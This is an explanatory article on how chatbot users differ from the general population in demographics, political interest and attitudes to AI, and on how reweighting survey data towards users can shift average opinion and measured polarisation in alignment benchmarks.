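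The survey also shows why a company can't infer its users' jobs from what they type. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things.

Programmers and managers make up about half of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey, and a reference population based on ChatGPT's users would represent them poorly. Research that treats "chatbot users" as a single population can therefore be seriously mistaken.

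### Who is missing from the figures

No source covers everyone who uses a chatbot. Teenagers under 18 use chatbots, but none of the age figures above includes them as a group. Pew interviewed only adults for its figures and studies teenagers in separate surveys. OpenAI removes users who say they are under 18, though a 16-year-old who gives a false age may remain in its data as an adult.

Many adults are missing as well. OpenAI's age shares leave out users who haven't stated an age, and these users may not have the same age profile as those who have. The Signals sample also excludes people who have refused to let OpenAI train on their messages (OpenAI 2026). They are probably more worried about privacy than the average user, which could matter for survey questions about surveillance or trust in companies.

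OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. It excludes messages from enterprise accounts and from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. An accountant who uses ChatGPT only through her employer's enterprise account doesn't appear in the data, but she would count as a user in Pew's survey.

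In early 2026 OpenAI did not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela and possibly some smaller countries. Some people there surely get around the restriction, but OpenAI's regional figures exclude them. General-population surveys don't have this gap. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, includes the opinions of Russians, so a developer who tuned ChatGPT to match every country in it would be tuning it partly to people who can't officially use it. Most chatbot users in China use Chinese products, and none of the figures from OpenAI or Anthropic cover them.

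### How quickly the profile has changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2023 Pew first asked Americans about using it. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of each age group that has used it since then.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
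| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Under-30s were eight times as likely as people aged 65 and over to use ChatGPT in 2023, but only about three times as likely in 2026. Although the gap in percentage points grew from 29 to 42 over the same period, the age mix of users depends on the ratios. The ratio of the under-30s' rate to the rate for all adults fell from 1.83 to 1.39, while the ratio for people aged 65 and over rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Using the 2023 profile to describe today's users would make them seem much too young.

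Most of this change happened in the last year. Between 2025 and 2026, use rose by 14 points among people aged 30 to 49 but only 3 points among under-30s, a change within the margin of error. But Pew changed its question in 2026. It used to ask people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had "ever used" it, and now it asks all adults which chatbots they use. The old wording seems to include people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so the real growth may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

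The gap between men and women has narrowed just as fast. In August 2024, when 33% of American adults had used a chatbot, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have done so. Eighteen months later, the difference was 3 points.

Growth in the United States may now slow. About seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and many of them say they aren't interested. Another 16% of non-users thought it somewhat likely and 5% highly likely. If exactly those 21% of non-users started, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

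## How far do users' values differ from those of the general population?

There is very little direct evidence about how chatbot users' values differ from the general population's on subjects such as religion, family life or democracy. Usage rates show how many young or wealthy people use chatbots, but not what those users think. Frequent users are more favourable to AI, and some surveys suggest that they also follow politics more closely.

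### Two parts of the gap

The gap in average opinion is the users' average minus the population's. For a yes/no question, the average is simply the share who say yes. Let u_g be group g's share of users and w_g its share of the population. Let m_g be the average opinion of everyone in the group, and m_g,users the average among the group's users. Then

gap = Σ_g (u_g − w_g) · m_g + Σ_g u_g · (m_g,users − m_g)

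The first sum is the composition effect and the second is within-group selection. They add up to the full difference between users and the population because both are measured from the same hypothetical average, Σ_g u_g · m_g, which is the average users would have if they were typical of their groups. The composition effect is this average minus the population's average, and within-group selection is the users' actual average minus this one.

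In the car-free streets example, young people were 30% of a city's adults but 60% of a chatbot's users. Suppose the users in each age group also support car-free streets more than that age group as a whole does.

| Age group | Share of adults | Share of users | Support in the group | Support among its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 35 and over | 70% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

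Support is 49% among adults and 65% among users, a gap of 16 percentage points. The composition effect accounts for 9 points of the gap: (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.7 + (0.4 − 0.7) × 0.4 = 0.09. Within-group selection accounts for the other 7 points: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Since the group average m_g includes the group's users, selection has less effect in groups where most people use chatbots. If American users and non-users of the same age differed by 10 points on some question, users under 30 would be 3.4 points from their age group's average (0.34 × 10), because 66% of that group uses chatbots. Users 65 and over would be 7.7 points from their group's average (0.77 × 10), because 23% of that group uses them.

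The choice of groups also affects how much of the gap is attributed to composition and how much to within-group selection, though the total gap stays the same. If graduates use chatbots more than other people and hold different values, a researcher who groups people only by age will count most of the resulting gap as within-group selection, while one who also groups them by education will count it as a composition effect.

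### The gap as a correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an expression for the whole gap that doesn't need any groups:

gap = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who are users, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much it varies across the population. The symbol ρ is the correlation between being a user and holding the opinion. It is positive if users are more likely than non-users to hold the opinion, and zero if they are equally likely. Meng defined f as the share of a population that a data set records, but the algebra is the same for any part of a population, including chatbot users.

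The identity follows from coding each person as 1 if they are a user and 0 if they aren't. The users' average opinion is the population average of (use × opinion), divided by f, the share of people who are users. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance of use and opinion, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of use is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), the square root in the formula. Meng stresses that the identity is exact and rests on no assumptions about probability.

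For a yes/no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.1, the gap depends on f as follows.

| Share who are users (f) | √((1 − f) / f) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 10 points |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.5 points |

The middle row matches the share of American adults who use chatbots, which is about half. At that share, a correlation of 0.1 means that users and non-users differ by about 10 points, for example 55% against 45%. Users then differ from the average of all adults by 5 points, because they make up about half of that average.

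Users of a less popular product can differ much more from the population. About 6% of American adults use Claude, so the same correlation would put its users about 20 points from the average adult and 21 points from adults who don't use it. That is a large gap, so the correlation is probably smaller for most questions.

Even a tiny correlation matters when only a small share of the population answers. Meng estimated that in a large survey about the 2016 presidential election, the correlation between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had answered and the correlation had been the same, the survey would have understated Trump's support by about 2.5 points. It would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people.

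Usage figures alone aren't enough to estimate a gap with the identity, because the correlation ρ depends on the opinions of both users and non-users. The identity also applies only to users who belong to the population. But if a survey finds a correlation, the identity can be used to calculate how large the gap would be.

### Party and political leaning

Party is a rough summary of many political opinions, and several surveys record it alongside AI use. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to use chatbots. Suppose the two parties are equally large and differ by 60 points on some question, a very wide partisan divide. If the users in each party were typical of it, the slight excess of Democrats among users would shift the users' average by only 0.3 points.

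The parties differ more in how much they use AI at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, a large American survey that questions the same people repeatedly. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI at work at least a few times a week. If the parties were the same size, Democrats would make up about 55% of these frequent users, which would move the average on the same very divisive question by nearly 3 points.

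Democrats are overrepresented among frequent users at work mainly because the parties differ in education and jobs, and education accounts for most of the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 17,369 people surveyed in 2024 and 2025, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same education, the gap between the parties in frequent use was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, the gap reversed.

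The study is limited as evidence about chatbot users because its definition of AI covers any computer that does or enhances a task people normally perform, and its questions are only about work. Bloom and Makridis also dropped people who never named a party other than "Independent", whose views may well be less partisan. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

More importantly, we can't tell from these usage rates whether the chatbot users in a group hold different values from the rest of that group. For example, Republicans who use ChatGPT every day could be more liberal on immigration than other Republicans.

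Older research found a clearer political divide. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward, in which conservatives trusted AI less and were more reluctant to adopt it. The 2026 figures suggest either that this reluctance has faded or that it no longer stops many conservatives from using a chatbot.

There is less evidence from Europe. In Britain, a City AM headline, *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, suggests a difference by party, but age or education could explain it. In Germany, Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 1,367 adults from December 2022 to October 2023 and surveyed them in February 2023 (*Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany*, 2025). Over the tracking period, 161 of them visited ChatGPT at least once.

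The study's statistical model adjusted for age, gender, education, income and time spent online, so its results mostly describe how ChatGPT users differ from non-users who are similar in those respects. Political leaning made no statistically significant difference. A one-standard-deviation change in leaning multiplied the odds of using ChatGPT by 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.01). The interval extends to a 31% reduction in the odds, so a fairly large political difference is still possible. The users were also early adopters who had volunteered to let a company track them, and half of them visited ChatGPT no more than four times.

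### Political interest and religion

The German study found clearer differences in how much people knew about politics. People one standard deviation higher in political knowledge had 1.41 times the odds of using ChatGPT. If knowledge is roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 among otherwise similar people, so the 0.1 in the worked example is realistic. People who had voted were also more likely to use ChatGPT, though people who debated politics online were less likely to.

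American polls show a similar pattern. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 39% of registered voters used AI on most days or every day, compared with 59% of "politically engaged" voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, recruited through online advertisements and text messages. In that poll, 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 15% among those planning to vote for Democrats and 17% among those planning to vote for Republicans, but only 9% among undecided voters.

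Neither American poll shows whether the difference would remain among people of the same age and education, and the second covered only one use of chatbots, a political one. Still, chatbot users may differ from other adults more in how interested they are in politics than in which side they take. A difference in interest might hardly change the average answer to a question about taxes, even if fewer users than non-users answered "don't know".

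Religion is one of the few wider values for which there is some direct evidence. Kacperski and colleagues found that among the 161 Germans who visited ChatGPT, members of religious organisations tended to use it in fewer weeks than non-members. They did not find that membership predicted whether someone visited ChatGPT at all. In this small group, the regular users were less religious than the occasional ones, so counting messages rather than people could make the user base look more secular. Membership is a crude measure of belief, though, especially in a country where many people belong to a church they rarely attend.

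### Attitudes to AI

Survey researchers most often compare users with other people on their attitudes to AI itself. Navigator Research's *views of ai and data centers* found that Americans who use AI daily or weekly are far more favourable towards it than those who don't. Some difference is almost inevitable, because people who dislike or distrust AI have a reason to avoid it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people why they didn't use chatbots, six in ten cited a lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next.

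The difference remains when researchers account for some other characteristics. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public about hypothetical AI systems that have experiences. People who used generative AI more were more supportive of developing such systems, more opposed to banning them and less likely to think they would be dangerous. The analysis accounted for age, gender, religiosity and left-right position, so these characteristics can't easily explain the result. In a separate sample of AI researchers, frequent use was associated with greater support for developers trying to build such systems, but not with opposition to a ban or with thinking the systems were less likely to be dangerous.

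Attitudes to AI also show that the two parts of the gap can have opposite effects. Young Americans use chatbots the most and are also the most pessimistic about AI. McClain reports that 48% of people under 30 expect it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those 65 and over. If these groups make up 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of adults, then 39.6% of all adults expect a negative effect. Among users, the figure would be about 40.8% if they were typical of their age groups. The composition effect of age therefore makes users about 1 point more pessimistic.

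Income has the opposite effect from age. Upper-income adults use chatbots the most and are the least pessimistic, at 33%, compared with 42% of the middle tier and 40% of the lower. If the lower, middle and upper tiers make up 30%, 50% and 20% of adults, users' income mix makes them about half a point less pessimistic. Both effects are small, and the difference Navigator Research found between frequent users and others probably outweighs them. A researcher who knew only the users' ages would conclude that they are slightly more worried about AI than other adults, when they are probably less worried.

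These surveys can't show whether people use chatbots because they like AI or like AI because they use chatbots. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a Pew survey to relate people's use of generative AI to their general attitudes to it, and raises this problem about its own analysis. The formula counts both explanations as within-group selection, though only the first is selection in the usual sense, and today's gap is the same size under either. But if using a chatbot changes people's opinions, the gap could grow even if nobody new started using one.

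In principle, the same could happen to wider values. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also cites work by Jackson and colleagues on 68 countries, which suggests that exposure to automation, including robots and AI, may make people less religious. That research covers automation in general, so it is only weak evidence about chatbots.

People's attitudes to AI are probably a poor guide to most of their other opinions, such as their views on divorce or the army. These attitudes may be a better guide to what people think about privacy, science or whether to trust large companies, so a benchmark with many questions on those topics could show a larger gap between users and the general population than one about family life.

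### An analogy with the early internet

The spread of the internet is a useful analogy, though it isn't evidence about chatbot users. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* notes that 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004. Suppose voters were evenly split on a question, and the correlation between looking online and giving a particular answer stayed at 0.1. The share of online information seekers giving that answer would then have differed from the share of all voters by about 24 points in 1996 and 8 points in 2004. The real correlation surely changed as more people went online, so these figures illustrate only the effect of the group's growth.

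Fifteen percent of voters expect to ask a chatbot about candidates, which is close to the figure for the internet in 2000 and far below the 49% of adults who use chatbots for any purpose. For a group that small, a correlation of 0.1 produces a gap of about 12 points from the general population, compared with 5 for all users. A developer who cares mainly about political answers may therefore need to consider this smaller group, whose opinions could be much further from the public's.

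In the German study, time spent online was one of the strongest predictors of using ChatGPT, so opinions that distinguish heavy internet users from other people may also distinguish chatbot users. To test this, a survey would have to put the same questions about values to people who are online and people who aren't. The telephone survey in Afrobarometer's *Africans Are Increasingly Online* can't provide that comparison because it covered only internet users in seven African countries and asked them about digital safety.

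### The missing comparison on wider values

None of these surveys compares users' and non-users' answers to the questions in OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is too old to make that comparison. For most questions about religion, family or democracy, the correlation between chatbot use and opinion is unknown.

The mix of countries that a global product's users come from could have a large effect on survey averages, even if each country's users were typical of that country. In GlobalOpinionQA, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians preferred a strong economy to a good democracy. If a user base had 10 percentage points more Americans and 10 points fewer Russians than the reference population, that alone would lower the share preferring a strong economy by about 4 points. By comparison, the party mix of American users shifted the average by 0.3 points, on a question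 chosen to be unusually divisive.

Pew may already have most of the data for a direct comparison in the United States. The people who reported their chatbot use in February 2026 belong to a standing panel, and many have presumably answered questions about religion and politics in other waves. About half of the 5,119 respondents were users. If each group has a margin of error of around 2.2 points, a researcher who linked the panel's waves could detect a difference of roughly 3 points between users and non-users, which would put users about 1.6 points from the average of all adults.

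## How does the gap distort estimates of polarisation?

A population split evenly between 1 and 10 on a ten-point scale has an average answer of 5.5, and so does one split evenly between 5 and 6. Comparing the average opinions of chatbot users and the general population therefore can't show which group is more divided.

Yes/no questions are an exception, because the average answer determines the spread. If a share p of people say yes, the variance is p(1 − p). In the car-free streets example, support was 49% among adults and 65% among users, so the variances are 0.25 and 0.23. The users are slightly less divided because their average is further from an even split. On longer scales, researchers have to measure disagreement separately from the average, and the result depends on the measure they use.

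### Four measures

Variance is the average squared distance from the average answer. On a scale from 1 to 10 it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 8.25 if equal numbers choose each of the ten answers, and 20.25 if half choose each extreme. It increases with spread of any kind, so it doesn't show whether answers form two camps or a wide scatter. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, though respondents may not.

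The simplest measure of how far apart two groups are, such as Democrats and Republicans, is the gap between their averages. It doesn't account for the size of the groups or any disagreement inside them. The researcher also has to choose the groups in advance, and will miss any camps that cut across them.

Van der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a score for how far answers gather around a single point on an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly against" to "strongly for". The score is 1 if everyone chooses the same answer, 0 if equal numbers choose each answer, and −1 if half choose each extreme.

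To calculate the score, a researcher splits the answers into layers, scores each layer, and averages those scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer. The documentation for agrmt, a software package that includes the score, gives an example with 1,000 answers on a seven-point scale, divided 30, 40, 210, 130, 530, 50 and 10. The least popular position has 10 answers, so the researcher first removes 10 from each of the seven positions. These form a perfectly even layer, which scores 0. One position is now empty, so the next layer consists of 20 answers from each of the other six. This continues until only 320 answers remain, all at position 5, and this last layer scores 1. The overall score is 0.61.

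If the occupied positions in a layer are next to one another, the layer's score is

1 − (S − 1) / (C − 1)

where S is the number of occupied positions and C is the number of positions on the scale. If there are gaps between them, the researcher multiplies this by a second term, U. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, explains how to calculate it. The researcher looks at every set of three positions of which exactly two are occupied. Let T be the number of sets in which the empty position is outside the other two, and D the number in which it is between them. Then

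U = ((C − 2)T − (C − 1)D) / ((C − 2)(T + D))

When there are no gaps between occupied positions, D is 0 and U is 1. In Ecker's example, only positions 2, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale are occupied. T and D are both 6, so U is −0.1 and the layer scores −0.07. If the three occupied positions were adjacent, the layer would score 0.67.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that is meant to detect opposed camps:

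polarisation = K × Σ_i Σ_j p_i^(1+a) · p_j · |y_i − y_j|

Here p_i is the share of people in group i, y_i is the group's position on the scale, and K is a constant that sets the units. The idea is that conflict grows with people's distance from their opponents and with the number of their allies. The term |y_i − y_j| measures the distance, and raising p_i to a higher power gives extra weight to large groups. If a were 0, the index would be K times the average distance between two people chosen at random. The larger a is, the more weight the index gives to people gathering into a few big groups.

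Esteban and Ray derived the index from a set of axioms, and concluded that these limit a to values above 0 and up to about 1.6. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, argue that this result depends on an unnecessary assumption, that individuals are infinitely divisible. Without it, the same axioms allow a broader family of indices, including some that avoid counter-intuitive rankings. Researchers who accept the axioms therefore still have to choose an index.

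The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In the earlier example, one town is spread evenly over a five-point scale and the other is split between points 2 and 4. Variance is higher in the evenly spread town (2 versus 1), but the Esteban–Ray index, with K and a both set to 1, is higher in the split town (0.50 versus 0.32).

### Why the mix of groups matters

The variance of a population made up of several groups has two parts:

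total variance = Σ_g w_g · v_g + Σ_g w_g · (m_g − m)²

Each group g has a share w_g of the population, an average opinion m_g and an internal variance v_g. The average opinion of the whole population is m. The first sum is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance between group averages.

The formula works because a person's difference from the overall average is their difference from their own group's average plus that group's difference from the overall average. Squaring this sum produces the two parts and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within each group, people's differences from the group's average cancel out.

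Now suppose there are only two groups, with shares w and 1 − w and averages that differ by d. The first group's average is (1 − w)d from the overall average and the second's is wd from it. The variance between groups is therefore

w(1 − w)² · d² + (1 − w)w² · d² = w(1 − w) · d²

If chatbot users and the general population contain the same two groups in different proportions, the amount of disagreement can differ between the two populations even when each group holds the same views in both. The disagreement that comes from differences between the groups is largest when they are equal in size, and it shrinks to zero as one group's share approaches 100%.

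Suppose people in one country give an average answer of 8 on a ten-point scale, people in another average 3, and the variance within each country is 4. The difference d is 5, so d² is 25.

| Share of the two countries | Within countries | Between countries | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 4 | 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 | 10.25 |
| 60% / 40% | 4 | 0.24 × 25 = 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 90% / 10% | 4 | 0.09 × 25 = 2.25 | 6.25 |
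| 95% / 5% | 4 | 0.0475 × 25 ≈ 1.19 | 5.19 |

If a survey has equal numbers of respondents from each country but 90% of a chatbot's users come from one of them, the survey overstates the variance among users, giving 10.25 when the users' variance is 6.25. If 95% of respondents come from one country and the users divide 60/40, the survey understates the variance, giving 5.19 when the users' variance is 10.0. Reweighting towards users can therefore either raise or lower measured polarisation.

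The table also shows that a change in shares affects the variance between countries much more when one group is small. Raising a group's share from 50% to 60% lowers the variance by only 4%, while a drop from 95% to 90% nearly doubles it.

When one country is more divided internally than the other, the within-country part also changes with each country's share of the people. Suppose the variance is 2 in the country that averages 8, and 6 in the country that averages 3. The total variance is now highest when the first country has 42% of the people, because a larger share for the more divided country adds internal disagreement.

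### One case, several answers

The agreement score requires the full distribution of answers in each country. Suppose that in the country with an average of 8, half the people answer 6 and half answer 10. In the other, half answer 1 and half answer 5. The averages and variances are the same as before. The Esteban–Ray index appears twice in the table because its groups can be either the countries or the sets of people who give the same answer. Its parameters K and a are both 1.

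| Measure | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10.25 | 6.25 | Lower |
| Gap between country averages | 5 | 5 | None |
| Agreement score | −0.04 | 0.14 | Lower |
| Esteban–Ray, groups are countries | 1.25 | 0.45 | Lower |
| Esteban–Ray, groups are answers | 0.88 | 0.96 | Higher |

The gap stays the same because it doesn't depend on how many people live in each country. With countries as groups, the Esteban–Ray index falls by almost two-thirds. It falls more than the variance because it doesn't measure disagreement within countries.

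The same index rises when each answer is treated as a group. The 50/50 mix has four camps, each with a quarter of the people. In the 90/10 mix, people are closer together on average, but nine out of ten belong to one of two large camps, at 6 and 10. This result also depends on a, because with a set to 0.5 the index falls from 1.75 to 1.49.

Chatbot users could therefore be "less polarised" than the general population by one measure but not by another, even when both measures use the same answers.

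### How divided is a real country?

A variance of 4 within each country is low for some questions that alignment researchers use. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, gives Americans' answers from 2017 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Of the 2,552 people who answered, 35% chose 10, 17% chose 1 and another 17% chose 5.

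Without survey weights, Americans' answers to this question have an average of 6.5 and a variance of 11.6, so Americans alone were more spread out than the two invented countries were together. Judged by variance, they were more divided than if they had answered evenly across the scale, which would give 8.25. Judged by the agreement score, they were slightly less divided, at about 0.08 compared with 0 for an even spread. The measures differ because the large group at 10 raises the agreement score, while the people at the opposite end of the scale increase the variance.

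When people within each country disagree this much, the mix of countries has less effect. Suppose another country had the same variance and an average of 3. Going from a 50/50 mix to a 90/10 mix would lower the total variance from 14.7 to 12.7, a drop of 13%, compared with 39% in the two-country example. The mix matters most for questions on which countries differ a lot but people within each country mostly agree.

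### Pooling many countries

Researchers who combine respondents from many countries have to decide how much weight to give each country. AmericasBarometer (2025) typically gives each national survey equal weight by scaling it to 1,500 respondents, while the European Social Survey recommends a weight that also accounts for population. Neither method is based on who uses chatbots.

In the World Values Survey, sample sizes vary far less between countries than populations do. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, Wave 7 has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, an average of about 1,470 each. China has 3,036 respondents and Chile has 1,000. The survey also supplies population weights, which give the number of people each respondent stands for. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists 458,827 for China and 18,730 for Chile, which multiplied by the sample sizes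 gives populations of 1.39 billion and 18.7 million. China has three times as many respondents as Chile, but 74 times as much weight when researchers use population weights.

These population totals appear to include children, though the survey interviews only adults. A country with a high share of children therefore gets somewhat more weight than its number of adults justifies.

Germany and China show how the choice affects estimates of polarisation. IHSN gives each of Germany's 1,528 respondents a weight of 54,097, for a total of 82.7 million people. OpenAI doesn't operate in China, so all of ChatGPT's official users in these two countries are in Germany. The sample sizes and populations are real, but suppose, for illustration, that the German average on some question is 8, the Chinese average is 3 and the variance within each country is 4.

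| What counts equally | Germany's share | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each respondent | 33% | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Each country | 50% | 5.5 | 10.25 |
| Each resident | 6% | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Each official ChatGPT user | 100% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Population weights and user weights both give low polarisation, but they put the apparent consensus at opposite ends of the scale. A developer who saw only the two low variances might conclude that the choice of population hardly mattered.

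User weights can also raise the variance. IHSN gives each of Indonesia's 3,200 respondents a weight of 83,656, for a total of 267.7 million people, so Germany has 24% of the two countries' combined population. With the same invented averages, population weights give a variance of 8.5. If a chatbot had as many users in Germany as in Indonesia, the variance among its users would be 10.25.

Even pooling respondents without weights can produce an unintended mix. The joint data set behind PLURAL combines two surveys, and ten countries, including Germany and Russia, took part in both. A researcher who adds up all the respondents therefore counts both samples from these countries. Interview dates also differ. According to GESIS, Americans answered the World Values Survey in spring 2017 and Indians in summer 2023, so some of the variance between countries may be change over time.

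The same choice affects research on alignment. Liu and colleagues suggested the "average human opinion distribution" as a possible target for models, since a model can't match every country at once. They used this average as a baseline, classing a model as over-aligned with a country if the model's answers were closer to that country's than the average was. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was over-aligned with some developed countries and under-aligned with Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

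If the baseline is an average that counts every country equally, Chile affects it as much as China does. Giving more weight to countries with many users would move the baseline towards those countries' opinions, and a model that had looked over-aligned with them might no longer look that way, even though its answers hadn't changed.

### American users

If all the users are American, the mix of countries is fixed, but other groups can still make up different shares of users and adults. Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at nearly the same rate, so if the parties are equally large, Democrats make up about 50.5% of users and the variance between parties is practically unchanged. Even among people who often use AI at work, where Democrats would make up about 55%, the variance falls by only 1%, because it depends on w(1 − w), where w is the Democratic share, and this product changes little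 near an even split.

Age has a larger effect. If people aged 65 and over are 23% of adults, they are about 11% of chatbot users. When their average answer to a question differs from younger people's by d points, the variance between the two age groups falls from 0.23 × 0.77 × d² among adults to 0.11 × 0.89 × d² among chatbot users, or by about 45%. With a 4-point difference on a ten-point scale, it would fall from 2.8 to about 1.6. On a question as divisive as the one about homosexuality, which has a total variance of 11.6, that would reduce disagreement by about 11%.

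Income works in the opposite direction. If upper-income people are 20% of adults, they are about 26% of users, which is closer to an even split. The variance between upper-income people and everyone else therefore rises by about a fifth, from 2.6 to 3.1 if the difference is again 4 points. A researcher can't simply add the changes from age and income, because the two are related. Users may be less divided than the general population on questions that separate old from young, such as some about social change, and more divided on questions that separate rich from poor.

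These calculations assume that users hold the same opinions as other people in their age or income group. If they don't, polarisation among users can differ from polarisation among all adults, even when each group makes up the same share of both populations.

Suppose Democrats average 8 on some question, Republicans average 3, and the variance within each party is 4. If the parties are equally large, the total variance is 10.25. Now suppose the Democrats who use chatbots average 7 and the Republicans who use them average 4, with the same party shares and the same variance within each party. The average is 5.5 in both populations, but among users the gap between the parties is 3 points instead of 5, and the total variance is 6.25 instead of 10.25. Comparing average opinion or party shares would not reveal any difference between users and all adults.

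Selection could just as easily increase measured polarisation. The German and American surveys of political interest suggest that chatbot users follow politics more closely than other people. If people who follow politics closely also hold more partisan opinions, users in the two parties might average 8.5 and 2.5, which would raise the total variance to 13.

Meng's identity for the gap in averages can also be used to work out how selection affects variance. Let s be the squared distance between a person's opinion and the population's average, so that s is large for people at either extreme. Then

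users' variance = population's variance + ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ_s − (gap in averages)²

As before, f is the share of the population who are users, but ρ is now the correlation between being a user and s, and σ_s is the standard deviation of s. The first two terms give the users' average squared distance from the population's average. The last term corrects for the difference between the users' average and the population's.

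For the American answers about homosexuality, σ_s is about 9.8. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if users and adults had the same average, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the variance by about 1, from 11.6 to 12.6. About 6% of adults use Claude, so for Claude the same correlation would raise the variance by nearly 4. A correlation of −0.1 would lower it by the same amounts. Even if we knew the gap in average opinion, we couldn't tell from it whether the true correlation is positive or negative.

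### What goes wrong for a developer

The distortions described here come from formulas, mostly applied to invented opinions, not from measurements of a real chatbot's users. The formulas prove that an error is possible and show its direction for a given mix of groups, but its size in practice depends on actual users' opinions.

A developer might use polarisation to decide how a chatbot should handle a topic. Suppose the chatbot presents several positions if the variance of people's answers is above 8.25, the variance of answers spread evenly across the scale, and otherwise gives only the most common position. The developer relies on a survey with equal numbers of people from two countries and finds a variance of 10.25. If 90% of the chatbot's users come from one of the countries, the variance among users is 6.25. The chatbot will present the topic as controversial, though most of its users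 are on the same side.

In the opposite case, 95% of the survey's respondents come from one country. The variance is 5.19, so the developer treats the topic as settled. But if users divide 60/40 between the countries, the variance among them is 10.0, and the chatbot will give a single answer even though 40% of users come from a country that leans the other way. This error is harder to notice, because a user who never sees a second position may not realise that many other users hold it.

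Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow spread in a model's answers may be appropriate when the reference population strongly agrees. They add that widely varying answers may reflect either real disagreement or only the model's own unsupported uncertainty. To tell which, a researcher has to know how much the intended population disagrees, and a survey of a different population may not show this.

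The researcher has to compare the share of people who give each answer as well as the amount of disagreement. If a model reversed every answer on the scale, turning each 1 into a 10 and each 2 into a 9, all four measures of polarisation would stay the same.

A developer who sees only the total variance also can't tell how much of the disagreement is between countries and how much is within them. That would require knowing the variance within each country and the gap between their averages. In the two-country example with equal shares, 61% of the variance is between countries, so a chatbot that knew a user's country could account for most of the disagreement by giving an answer typical of that country. On the question about homosexuality, the variance of 11.6 is entirely among Americans, so knowing that a user is American would not reduce it.

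Researchers could make such errors easier to find by publishing the distribution of answers for each country or group alongside any pooled figure. A developer could then recalculate polarisation using different shares of users from each. If a topic stays contested under every plausible mix, the exact shares hardly matter. But if raising one country's share by 10 percentage points changes the topic from contested to settled, the developer needs better data on who the users are.

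## How can a survey be reweighted to represent users?

A developer who knows roughly who a chatbot's users are can make an existing survey resemble them by *reweighting*, which means counting some respondents more and others less. There are six steps:

1. Define the user base and the period. American adults who ever use a chatbot are a different target from people who sent ChatGPT a message last week.
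2. Find out the make-up of that user base, such as the share of users in each age group.
3. Choose variables that both the survey and the figures on users record, in the same categories.
4. Compute a weight for each respondent.
5. Estimate the share of users who would give each answer, not only the average.
6. Report the uncertainty, including uncertainty about who the users are.

The second and third steps often limit what is possible. Surveys and companies' figures on their users rarely use the same categories. For example, OpenAI's youngest age group ends at 24, while Pew's ends at 29. A researcher who has each respondent's exact age can regroup the survey to match. OpenAI also revises its figures, so a researcher should record which edition they used. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides a version number and a data dictionary for this purpose, and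 its licence lets anyone reuse the data with attribution.

### Keeping only the users

If a survey asks about chatbot use, the researcher can simply drop everyone who doesn't use one and keep the survey's own weights for the rest:

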